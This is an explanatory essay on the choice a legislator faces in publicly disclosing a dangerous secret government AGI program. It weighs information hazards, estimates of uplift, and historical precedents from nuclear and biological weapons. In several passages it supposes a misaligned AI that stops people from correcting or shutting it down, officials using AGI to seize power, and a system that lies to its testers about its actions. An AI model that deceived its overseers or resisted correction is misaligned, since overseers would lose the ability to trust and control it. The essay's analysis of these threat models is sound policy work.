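# Public warning and information hazards in disclosing a secret AGI program

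## What choice does a legislator face on learning of a dangerous secret AGI program?

A legislator with access to classified information may learn that a government is secretly building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as the best humans at essentially all cognitive work, and that the effort is dangerous. The legislator must then decide whether to warn the public. This is difficult partly because a warning can itself do damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

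In the standard case, a member of an intelligence committee attends a closed briefing where officials describe a classified effort to build AGI. The officials admit that the program is dangerous, or the member concludes this from what they present. Hardly anyone outside the room knows about the program. The member can stay silent, press for changes inside the government, warn the public in general terms, disclose part of what the officials said, or release all of it.

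No government AGI program of this kind is publicly known as of December 2026. The evidence on how such a choice would turn out therefore comes from nuclear, biological and surveillance secrets, cryptography, and the secrecy already surrounding the most advanced commercial AI.

### What the officials might be describing

A classified program is a government activity whose existence or main facts are secret by law, so that only people with a clearance and a reason to know may learn of them. If the government admits that a program exists and conceals only the details, a legislator can criticise it in public without revealing anything secret. If the program's existence is also secret, even saying "I am worried about the AGI program" reveals that it exists. The same problem arises when a company builds AGI under state direction and the main facts are classified.

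"Dangerous" could mean several things in such a briefing. Testers may have found that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Security staff may doubt that they can protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies the weights has the system without having to repeat the research or pay for the training. The program may lack a convincing safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Or the system may work exactly as its developers intended, and the danger may come from the people who give it orders.

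Publicity helps with some of these dangers more than others. Outside experts can find the flaws in a weak safety case if somebody shows it to them, and voters can object to a plan to use the system against them. But publicly stating that the model's weights are badly guarded helps thieves, so the better first move in that case is probably to demand better security privately.

### Five options

1. Silence. The member keeps the secret and leaves the matter to the officials in charge.
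2. Pressure inside government. The member questions officials in closed hearings, writes classified letters, tries to hold up the program's money, or recruits other cleared legislators (elected members with lawful access to classified facts, usually through an oversight committee). Nothing reaches the public.
3. A general warning. The member tells the public that something about the government's AI work is alarming and calls for hearings or a law, but uses no classified fact to do so.
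4. Partial disclosure. The member releases some facts about the program and deliberately withholds others. In the most cautious version, a risk-only disclosure, the public learns what the danger is but not how anyone built the system or how the harm would come about.
5. Full release. The member puts out everything, documents included.

A member can combine these options, and will usually have tried pressure inside government before considering the others. The member can also choose when to disclose. In a timed release, the member sets a later date or ties the disclosure to a stated event, such as the start of a new training run.

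American law leaves some room for all five options. The House and Senate intelligence committees have procedures for releasing classified facts in the public interest, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say as part of their legislative work. The officials who brief them have no such protection, which is one reason to consider the legislator's choice separately from an ordinary whistleblower's.

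### What can go wrong either way

The first worry about speaking is that it may spur on a rival state, meaning a foreign government that is building, or could build, AGI in competition with the program. How serious this is depends on what the rival is already doing. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI. If he is right, news of an American crash program could start a race. The news would have less effect if Beijing has its own program or already assumes that Washington has one.

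Disclosure may also reveal what the system can do. Suppose it can break into a certain kind of computer network. A government that runs such networks would secure them, and the program would lose an advantage. Another government might learn only that such break-ins are possible, and assign its own people to develop a way to do them.

Disclosure can also reveal dangerous techniques, such as a training method that shortens the path to AGI or a way of causing mass harm that the system worked out during testing. The measure of this damage is uplift, which is what a disclosed fact lets a recipient do that it otherwise could not have done, or would have done later. A legislator's memory of a briefing probably provides little uplift, because briefings for politicians mostly cover results, costs and risks, and don't include model weights. Documents can provide far more, so going from partial disclosure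 to full release is a much bigger step than a list of the options suggests.

If the legislator stays silent, the program's staff and their superiors remain almost the only judges of its safety. They may be very able, but they are few, they cannot publish their findings for others to check, and they work for people who want results. If the system is misaligned and they miss it, there may be nobody else able to notice. Humans could then lose control of a system that matches or beats the best of them at nearly everything, and be unable to correct it or shut it down.

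Officials could use a secret AGI to seize power even if the system works as intended. People who want to take over a state ordinarily need the help of soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom can refuse. AGI could do much of that work. If a handful of officials command the system and nobody else knows it exists, they might act before courts, legislators or voters realise they need to resist. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued against building AGI in secret because of the risks of both technical failure and a seizure of power.

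Much of the disagreement about going public is about which of these dangers is nearer. Someone who thinks a rival is months behind and the program's safety work is merely untidy will favour pressure inside government. Someone who thinks the staff can no longer correct the system and officials have stopped listening will see the rival's reaction as a weaker reason for silence. A briefed legislator has better information on these points than the public does, though most of it comes from the people who run the program.

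### What is on the public record

The closest thing to a public proposal for such a program is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), from November 2024. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, and all twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

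The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is remembered for its secrecy as well as its size. The commissioners asked for scale and speed, but their recommendation does not call for hiding the program. They wanted multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. They also wanted items in the AI supply chain to get a "DX rating", the top priority level in American defense procurement, which moves a project's orders ahead of others.

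They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then set a higher bar by adding that these would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The definition appears again in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (March 2026), a paper on Chinese open AI models.

On the day of publication, a freelance journalist objected in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Chan's testimony, if correct, gives that objection some support, because there is no race unless a rival is also competing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the commission's next annual report urged Congress to start a sweeping initiative on quantum technology. No Manhattan-style AGI program has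 become public since the 2024 recommendation.

Secrecy entered federal AI policy in 2026 as part of the government's review of models that private companies build. This secrecy is not evidence of a secret AGI program.

The review began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the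 government choose together. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing.

It is unclear how voluntary this is in practice. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note for clients of the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect no penalties for companies that stay out, but think those companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

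The government also has stronger tools than the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over the framework, says in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave the AI company Anthropic ninety minutes on 12 June to comply with a directive. This led to two of Anthropic's models being suspended worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

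A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while agencies carry out the order.

The best document is a letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) to two White House officials. Budd did not claim to know independently that the instruction existed, so the letter shows only that a senator took the reports seriously. He shared the administration's worries, writing that the country could not ignore the risk of adversaries extracting its technology, and he praised the National Security Agency's expertise. He still asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", and pointed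 out that CAISI had used its published work to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If a legislator ever did raise an alarm, published evaluations would also let people compare it with test results they already trusted.

### The dispute over the unreleased framework

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Some of the contents still got out within days. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework had one large exemption, for models whose developers make them openly available. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to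 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations of the left and right had signed a letter asking the White House to release its AI framework. That month Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests frontier models and assesses severe risks (Fingerlakes1.com, *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). His request differed from the coalition's because a classified briefing would inform senators but not the public. In October two Democratic senators demanded answers about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

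On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It wanted the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of those taking part. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complained that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. In court, its lawyers argued more narrowly that Trump's order makes only the benchmarking classified, and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had reportedly shared it with private companies.

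In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it refused the core of the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), citing the government's letter and index, reports that it withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages and deemed no part of any page fit for release. The records are the framework itself (seven pages, dated 31 July), a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 28 messages to AI labs about which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

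The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which contradicts the plaintiff's view that the document is unclassified. For the messages, it also cited confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

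Nobody outside can tell whether those seven pages contain anything an adversary could use. They might list thresholds that would help someone design a model to stay just below them, or they might describe routine procedure. Voters would be in much the same position if a legislator warned them about a program they could not inspect.

The records in dispute contain no sign of a secret AGI program. They deal with models that companies have built and intend to release. A government program would need its own chips, staff and money, and the index lists nothing about any of these. That is fairly weak evidence against such a program, since a well-kept secret would not appear in the index either.

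Some oversight of the companies is now public. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord, which he posted online. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe it as voluntary, with commitments to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. These commitments apply to companies and would not cover a laboratory run by the government.

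## What is gained when the public is warned?

People who favour warning the public expect several benefits. Outside experts could find mistakes in the program's safety case. Voters and the rest of the legislature could restrain or stop the program. A small group would find it harder to use AGI to seize power, and other governments could negotiate over the program once they knew it existed. Each benefit depends on the public learning a different fact, so a legislator may be able to secure one benefit without revealing the fact needed for another.

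### More people to check the work

Daniel Kokotajlo made the fullest argument for outside checking in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025). He was thinking mainly of a company that has confided in the White House, but most of his reasoning also applies to a government-run laboratory.

He guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this gap because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing to catch up, and being shut down. Meanwhile, they would use the system to automate their own research, so their internal systems could become far stronger while everyone outside was still arguing about the old ones.

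During those months, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest systems were aligned, and a similarly small number of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo compared this with the Manhattan Project, when some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and concluded that the test was safe. He expected an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes but fewer calculations, because nobody has laws for predicting an AI system's goals from its training, as physicists do for predicting a rocket's path.

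He then distinguished alignment flaws that remain until somebody notices and fixes them from flaws that lead the system to prevent people from doing so. A single flaw of the second kind could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, and he expected a hurried project to have at least a few. He therefore thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe to be aligned. The numbers in his footnote are hard to interpret, because he gave 45% in total to the five kinds of misalignment he defined and most of the rest to two categories he never defined.

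Kokotajlo estimated that publicity would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to analysing safety cases, looking for misalignment in the models and doing alignment research. If "a few dozen" means about thirty people, that is 300 to 30,000. He proposed that developers post their best internal test results once their systems pass certain scores, publish a safety case that employees may criticise freely, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. Under this middle course, the public would know what the systems can do and could watch the people making the decisions, and scientists could study the models, but terrorists would not get the weights. Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race, but he has changed his mind. He said he was not confident in the argument and was even less confident in any particular set of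 policies.

Nearly all of this gain comes from access, but a senator who announces that the safety case is weak gives outside experts a reason to worry without giving them anything to check. Giving another fifty experts clearances and bringing them in would provide part of the benefit more quietly. The first few independent reviewers would probably find more than the thousandth. Kokotajlo predicted that the White House would resist even this, since every outsider is a leak risk. He may be right, but it would still make sense to demand cleared reviewers first and treat a public warning as leverage if officials refuse.

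### Restraint by voters and Congress

The democratic argument for warning the public is that citizens have a claim to decide whether their government should build AGI at all, even if the program's engineers are excellent and no one finds a flaw in their work. But some policies stop working once they are public, so voters cannot approve them in detail beforehand.

Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two defences of secrecy in the political theorist Dennis Thompson's 1999 essay "Democratic Secrecy". The first is necessity, because publicity would undermine some policies that citizens might well approve if they had the opportunity. The second is what Thompson called "second order publicity about first order secrecy", in which the public knows and debates the rules about what officials may hide, and officials then hide particular things under those rules.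 Voters consent to the arrangement in advance and judge later how officials used it.

An AGI program could meet that standard. Congress could vote openly for a classified program, set limits on what it may do and require independent audits, without publishing anything about how the system works. The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project-like program was public and revealed no technical secrets.

If the government hides the program's existence, nobody gets to vote on such rules. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls this a "deep" secret, one in which a small group of similar officials conceals the fact that it is concealing anything. With a shallow secret, the public knows that officials are withholding something but not what it is. The distinction comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who drew it for private disputes in 1988. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on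 how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

He gives two reasons why consent cannot justify deep secrets. Officials who believe the public would approve have no good way to test that belief, because a test would mean telling enough people to make the secret shallower. And if voters let a small group pursue policies that nobody else can learn about or influence, they have given up self-government on the matter instead of delegating it.

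Pozen also points out that freedom of information requests and lawsuits work only for people who already know roughly what to ask for. A nonprofit could sue for the White House's AI testing framework because the framework was only a shallow secret, but nobody can sue for the records of a program they have never heard of. Disclosing that an AGI program exists may therefore deliver a large part of the democratic benefit, even without any technical detail.

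Some people defend deep secrecy in extreme cases, usually citing the Manhattan Project. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Dorota Mokrosinska describes Gabriel Schoenfeld's argument that self-preservation is the most fundamental business of democratic government, so the bomb project's contribution to national survival outweighed the loss of accountability. She replies that if a grave enough threat suspends accountability, each new threat becomes a reason to lower the bar. At most, she thinks, a community may look back on the secrecy and find no reason to regret it. That is less reassuring for AGI than it was for the bomb, since one feared outcome is that humans can no longer correct anything.

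Pozen is more accepting of secrecy. He finds a hidden policy less objectionable when officials have clear legal authority, face a crisis, pursue narrow and uncontroversial aims, would do severe harm by disclosing it, and acknowledge it as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. An AGI program might well meet the condition on harm, but its aims could hardly be called narrow.

Pozen's theory also creates a problem for a legislator who wants to speak publicly. Pozen regards members of Congress as the public's natural stand-ins, so a secret is already shallower and more legitimate when a varied group of them knows it. By briefing the legislator, officials have partly answered the complaint that the secrecy is undemocratic.

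Briefing a member of Congress is a poor substitute for informing the electorate if the member can neither stop the program nor tell anyone about it. The political scientist Rahul Sagar is pessimistic about how much lawmakers can do. According to the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security's summary of his book, *Secrets and Leaks*, lawmakers and judges often defer to the executive because they lack the relevant information and cannot gauge the harm that disclosure would do. *Rahul Sagar's Secret Leaks Reviewed by Eric Posner* gives the example of the few members who knew about torture and surveillance under George W. Bush. They could object in private, but the executive could ignore them.

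But Sagar has little more faith in outsiders. *Live and Let Leak* (Shafer, 2014) reports that Sagar wants unauthorised disclosures to remain illegal because no single official can be certain which of them will serve the public interest. He worries especially about anonymous leaks, because their audience cannot easily tell whether the source has a partisan motive. *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of his book in a CIA publication, adds that people without inside knowledge struggled to judge what Edward Snowden's disclosures meant.

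This is less of a problem when a legislator speaks openly, because voters can see the legislator's party, record and ambitions. They still can't see the evidence. Sagar's doubt therefore applies most to technical questions, such as whether a particular training run is safe to start. It applies much less to whether a government should be building AGI with almost no oversight, because voters can judge that without knowing any machine learning.

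### Seizures of power and negotiations abroad

A warning also reaches the people whose help a small group would need to take over a state. Officers and civil servants can think in advance about which orders they would refuse. Congress can require more than one body to approve the system's instructions. Kokotajlo counted this among the benefits of openness.

One reader who replied to a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that power will belong to whoever sets the system's goals. If the developers went public and tried to set up a democratic process, the reader expected the government to take control and subvert it, perhaps while making it still look democratic. The reader added that nobody has a workable method for combining the preferences of all humanity. This is a serious objection to the hope that publicity will make AGI democratic. It is a weaker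 objection to the more modest claim that publicity would give plotters fewer of the months of unobserved work they need. Even that claim depends on timing, since a warning is of little use once the system can replace soldiers and clerks.

A public warning could help diplomacy, since governments can't openly agree to limit a program that one of them denies having. The benefit is limited, though, because the rival most worth negotiating with probably knows already. Kokotajlo points out that Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project even though its leaders hid it from most of Congress. If Chinese spies have discovered the program, China's leaders would learn little from a public warning, and the two governments could talk in private anyway. The warning would mostly benefit allies and neutral states with smaller intelligence services, and the legislators who would have to ratify an agreement and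 pay for inspections.

### Richard McCarthy and biological weapons, 1969

The closest historical case of a legislator rousing the public against a secretive weapons program had encouraging results in the United States but discouraging ones abroad. On 4 February 1969, Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from Buffalo, New York, watched an NBC item on chemical weapons. According to the CBW Events chronology, he later indicated that the broadcast showed how little Congress had known about these programs.

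He relied very little on classified facts. The Army gave him and other members a closed briefing that March, but his campaign ran on television reporting, letters to officials and public documents. When he told reporters in July that the Pentagon was seeking a new "chemical cluster weapon for toxic payloads", he was citing a Defense Department advertisement. The Spectator's *Open secret* (1970), a review of his book about the campaign, stresses how much information was publicly available. His case is therefore good evidence for the value of a general warning, but it is almost no help in judging what a leak would have added.

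McCarthy was helped by an Army plan to send about 809 railway carloads of obsolete poison gas across the country and dump them in the Atlantic. Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* describes how a public outcry and critics in Congress, including McCarthy, got the shipment halted while officials studied other ways to destroy the gas. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), the transcript of a hearing on 30 April, lists him as present although he was not a senator. That same day, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked the White House for a policy review and cited McCarthy's inquiries as one source of the criticism the administration could expect.

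Congress acted before the president did. In early July a Senate committee cut the program's funds. The Press' *Chemical Warfare U.S. Bid To Cut Programme* (1969) called the cut the first concrete step by Congress to curb a largely secret effort. The paper gave much of the credit to Senator Thomas McIntyre and noted that the committee was conservative and had usually defended military programs. A law passed that November required regular reports to Congress on chemical and biological spending.

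On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defence. He also backed the aims of a British draft treaty against biological weapons and promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war (Nixon, 1969).

Public pressure was only part of the reason Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons. The review, which took about six months and involved every relevant agency, found that these weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that planners also feared poorer hostile states would acquire germ weapons as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal, and that criticism of herbicide use in Vietnam probably mattered too. A case study summarised in Virtual Biosecurity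 Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. McCarthy seems to have helped put the issue on the agenda, but the decision was easy because the military was not giving up much.

Nobody should expect that of AGI. Officials building it in secret presumably think it will be decisive, and they would fight much harder to keep it.

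The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own program, much of it behind a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspections. American publicity had restrained the American program and helped to produce the treaty, but it could not restrain a government that was willing to cheat and able to hide its program from its own citizens. An AGI agreement that followed a public warning would have the same weakness unless the parties could verify compliance.

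### Oppenheimer's call for candour, 1953

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, faced a problem much like the legislator's. He had just chaired a State Department panel on disarmament, which recommended in a secret report that the government be frank with Americans about the arms race. In July 1953 he made the case publicly in "Atomic Weapons and American Policy", an article in *Foreign Affairs*, without giving the size of the arsenal. He complained that a democracy decides badly when the essential facts are known "in secrecy and in fear, only to a few men". He thought Soviet leaders already understood the general scale of the danger and American voters did not.

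The Eisenhower administration was already working on a publicity effort called Operation Candor. Early drafts of a presidential speech described mutual destruction at length, and Eisenhower found them too grim. He delivered the final version, "Atoms for Peace," to the United Nations on 8 December. In it he disclosed that the United States had conducted 42 nuclear tests since 1945, that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and that hydrogen weapons reached the equivalent of millions of tons of TNT. He also said that the stockpile had many times the explosive power of everything fired or dropped in the Second World War. He did not say how many weapons there were or how fast the country was making them.

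This partial disclosure gave the scale of the danger but kept the designs secret, and there is no sign that it helped anyone build a bomb. It also did not slow the nuclear buildup. The speech's proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but the American stockpile grew from over a thousand weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1960. Telling people about a danger does not give them a way to act on it, and Eisenhower had offered voters no decision to make about the arsenal. Later that December, the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, which it never restored in his lifetime.

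### The resignations of autumn 2026

The most recent test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month described a surge of public attention to AI risk. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

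The effect on policy is much less clear. The technology companies reached their accord with Trump in late September. In October Anthropic announced that it had given staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. These steps move toward what the critics wanted, but they are voluntary, and nobody has shown that the resignations caused them. The binding rules that take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027 were already law when Coxon resigned.

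Coxon and Robinson also had an advantage the legislator would lack. They were warning about famous companies whose products people use and whose safety reports anyone can read, so listeners who doubted them could check for themselves.

### Panic, indifference and party

Sociologists who have studied disasters since the 1950s, including Enrico Quarantelli, have found that mass panic is rare. The public reacted to the gas trains in 1969 by demanding that the Army stop them. Officials nevertheless often fear that an alarming announcement will cause panic, and Eisenhower's discomfort with his own drafts came partly from this fear. A fall in share prices seems more likely than panic. It would do real harm, but far less than losing control of an AGI.

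Indifference is the more likely failure. The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015) argues that transparency laws rest on optimistic assumptions about citizens, who rarely use the information that governments disclose. Vague warnings also do badly, as Senator Ron Wyden found with his early hints about surveillance. However, a warning can work without moving the average citizen. Most people who watched NBC that evening in 1969 presumably did nothing, but one viewer was a member of Congress, and that was enough. A warning needs an audience of journalists, scientists, campaigners and other legislators who know what to ask for next. A legislator can give them a starting point by telling them that a program exists and naming the hearing or vote that should follow.

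Partisanship is harder to overcome. When a member of the opposing party warns about a president's secret program, half the country has a reason to dismiss the warning, and Sagar's worry about partisan motives would apply to a named speaker almost as much as to an anonymous one. AI has so far been less partisan than most subjects. Groups on the left and right jointly asked for the White House framework, and Senator Budd, a Republican, urged the administration to let its testers publish. McCarthy also got his first real result from a committee that was not known for being sympathetic. A legislator would probably gain more by getting even one cleared colleague from the president's party to join the warning than by releasing another classified fact.

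## Which facts about an AGI program are dangerous to reveal?

A legislator who has decided to speak must still choose which facts to leave out. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, counts a risk as an information hazard even if the information has not spread yet, so a badly guarded file is a hazard before anyone has opened it. Bostrom was compiling a catalogue, and he did not try to work out how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information. Four of his types matter most here:

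- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an AGI program, the clearest example is the model weights.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A legislator might reveal in one sentence what kind of practice problems the system trained on, and a good laboratory could work out the rest. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can help imitators, so announcing that AGI exists carries some of this hazard too.
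- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. If a legislator names the published research that led to the breakthrough, rival laboratories learn which papers to read first.
- A template hazard comes from giving others a model to copy. Bostrom mentions organisational structures that a competitor might imitate. A detailed account of how officials took over company data centers and avoided outside review could show another government how to do the same.

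Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. For example, if officials rushed to strike one sentence of a legislator's speech from the record, foreign intelligence services would know which sentence to study.

### Who gains from each fact

How useful a fact is depends on who receives it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which people gain the most from a publication because they are skilled enough to apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. A scientific insight therefore helps strong laboratories that had narrowly missed it, while model weights help people who could never afford the training. A rival state with plenty of chips would want the program's training method, whereas a criminal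 group could do nothing with the method but a great deal with the weights.

The table applies this reasoning to the facts a legislator might learn, assuming the legislator describes each one in outline. The exceptions are the last two rows, where the details make the fact useful.

| Fact | Who gains uplift | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|
| The program exists | A rival state that did not know; companies and criminal groups gain almost nothing | The chance to debate the program at all |
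| Budget and computing power | A rival state, which can judge the scale of the effort; companies gain a little | A sum that Congress can question or cut |
| Capability level | A rival state and competing companies, which learn what is achievable | A sense of how urgent the matter is |
| Test failures and incidents | Few recipients, unless the account explains how to trigger the failure | The most direct evidence of danger |
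| Intended uses | A rival state, especially if it is the target | Grounds for objecting, above all to uses against citizens |
| The safety case | A rival state and companies, if the text describes the system's design | Experts can check the reasoning if they get the text |
| Security weaknesses | A rival state's spies and criminal hackers, immediately | Very little until someone fixes them |
| Training methods | A rival state and companies with enough chips | Almost nothing for voters; something for safety researchers |
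| Model weights | All three, including criminal groups that could never train the system | Independent testing, which supervised access could also provide |

The public gains most from learning that the program exists and which tests it has failed, and a rival couldn't learn how to build anything from either fact. Revealing that the program exists could still affect a race between states. Security weaknesses, training methods and weights are of little use to voters but very useful to others who obtain them, so a legislator has almost no reason to publish them. Capability level and intended uses are harder to judge, because the facts that would alarm voters might also interest a foreign military.

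The amount of detail disclosed can matter more than the kind of fact. For example, reporting that a system deceived its testers warns the public, but publishing a transcript that shows which instructions led to the deception might also help someone produce the same behaviour in another system.

### Estimating uplift

A rough estimate of the harm from disclosing a fact to one recipient multiplies three quantities:

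expected harm = chance the recipient lacks the fact × chance the fact changes what the recipient does × damage if it does

Suppose the legislator knows that the system failed an honesty test by lying to its testers about its own actions, and also knows of a new training method that cuts the computing power needed for AGI by 90%. The damage from a rival state learning either fact is rated from 0 to 100, where 100 is the harm if the rival got the finished system today. All the numbers are invented.

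| | Failed honesty test | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the rival lacks the fact | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance it changes what the rival does | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Damage if it does | 5 | 50 |
| Expected harm | 0.2 | 21 |

On these figures, revealing the method does about a hundred times as much harm as revealing the failed test, although the rival is slightly less likely to know about the test. If the rival's spies have almost certainly stolen the method, the chance that the rival lacks it falls to 0.05 and the expected harm drops to 1.5, which is still more than seven times the figure for the test. The legislator would then have to repeat the calculation for companies and criminal groups and add up the results.

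The damage figure should include only the difference that disclosure makes. If the rival would have found the method on its own in six months, the damage is the harm it can do by having the method six months early. Damage can also be negative, because a rival that hears about the failed honesty test might examine its own system more carefully, which would make everyone safer.

Multiplying these factors is useful in an argument with officials, even though nobody could defend the exact numbers. If any factor is close to zero, so is the harm, unless the damage would be enormous. An official who objects to a disclosure should therefore be able to explain why the rival doesn't already know the fact, what the rival would do differently, and how bad that would be.

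Shevlane and Dafoe's framework includes factors similar to the first two. They call the first "counterfactual possession", meaning that an attacker would get the knowledge even without publication, and the second "absorption and application capacity". They argue that researchers shouldn't justify a risky paper on the grounds that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they want the whole field to make. A legislator should be similarly suspicious of the argument that "it will leak anyway", since everyone else with a clearance could say the same.

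### What Soviet intelligence knew about the bomb

Officials may be most confident about the first factor, since they can assure the legislator that the rival doesn't know. The Manhattan Project shows that such assurances can be badly wrong.

In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the atomic bomb under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for, according to the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. When Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste, became suspicious about the spending, the war secretary essentially asked him to trust the department. However, Patterson (1945) recorded in a War Department memo that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House appropriations subcommittee, and that members had heard a good deal about it from constituents.

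Soviet intelligence had much better information. Britain secretly decided in 1941 to begin bomb research, and an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets within days, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) describes later leaks from inside the American project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on detailed information about the bomb, Theodore Hall supplied the basic science of the implosion design, and the machinist David Greenglass sent a crude sketch with twelve pages of notes.

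The project's security staff thought they had prevented this. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. The Federation's *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, nevertheless credited prompt action with stopping any substantial amount of information from getting out. An official who briefed a legislator that year could have sincerely said that the Russians had learned very little.

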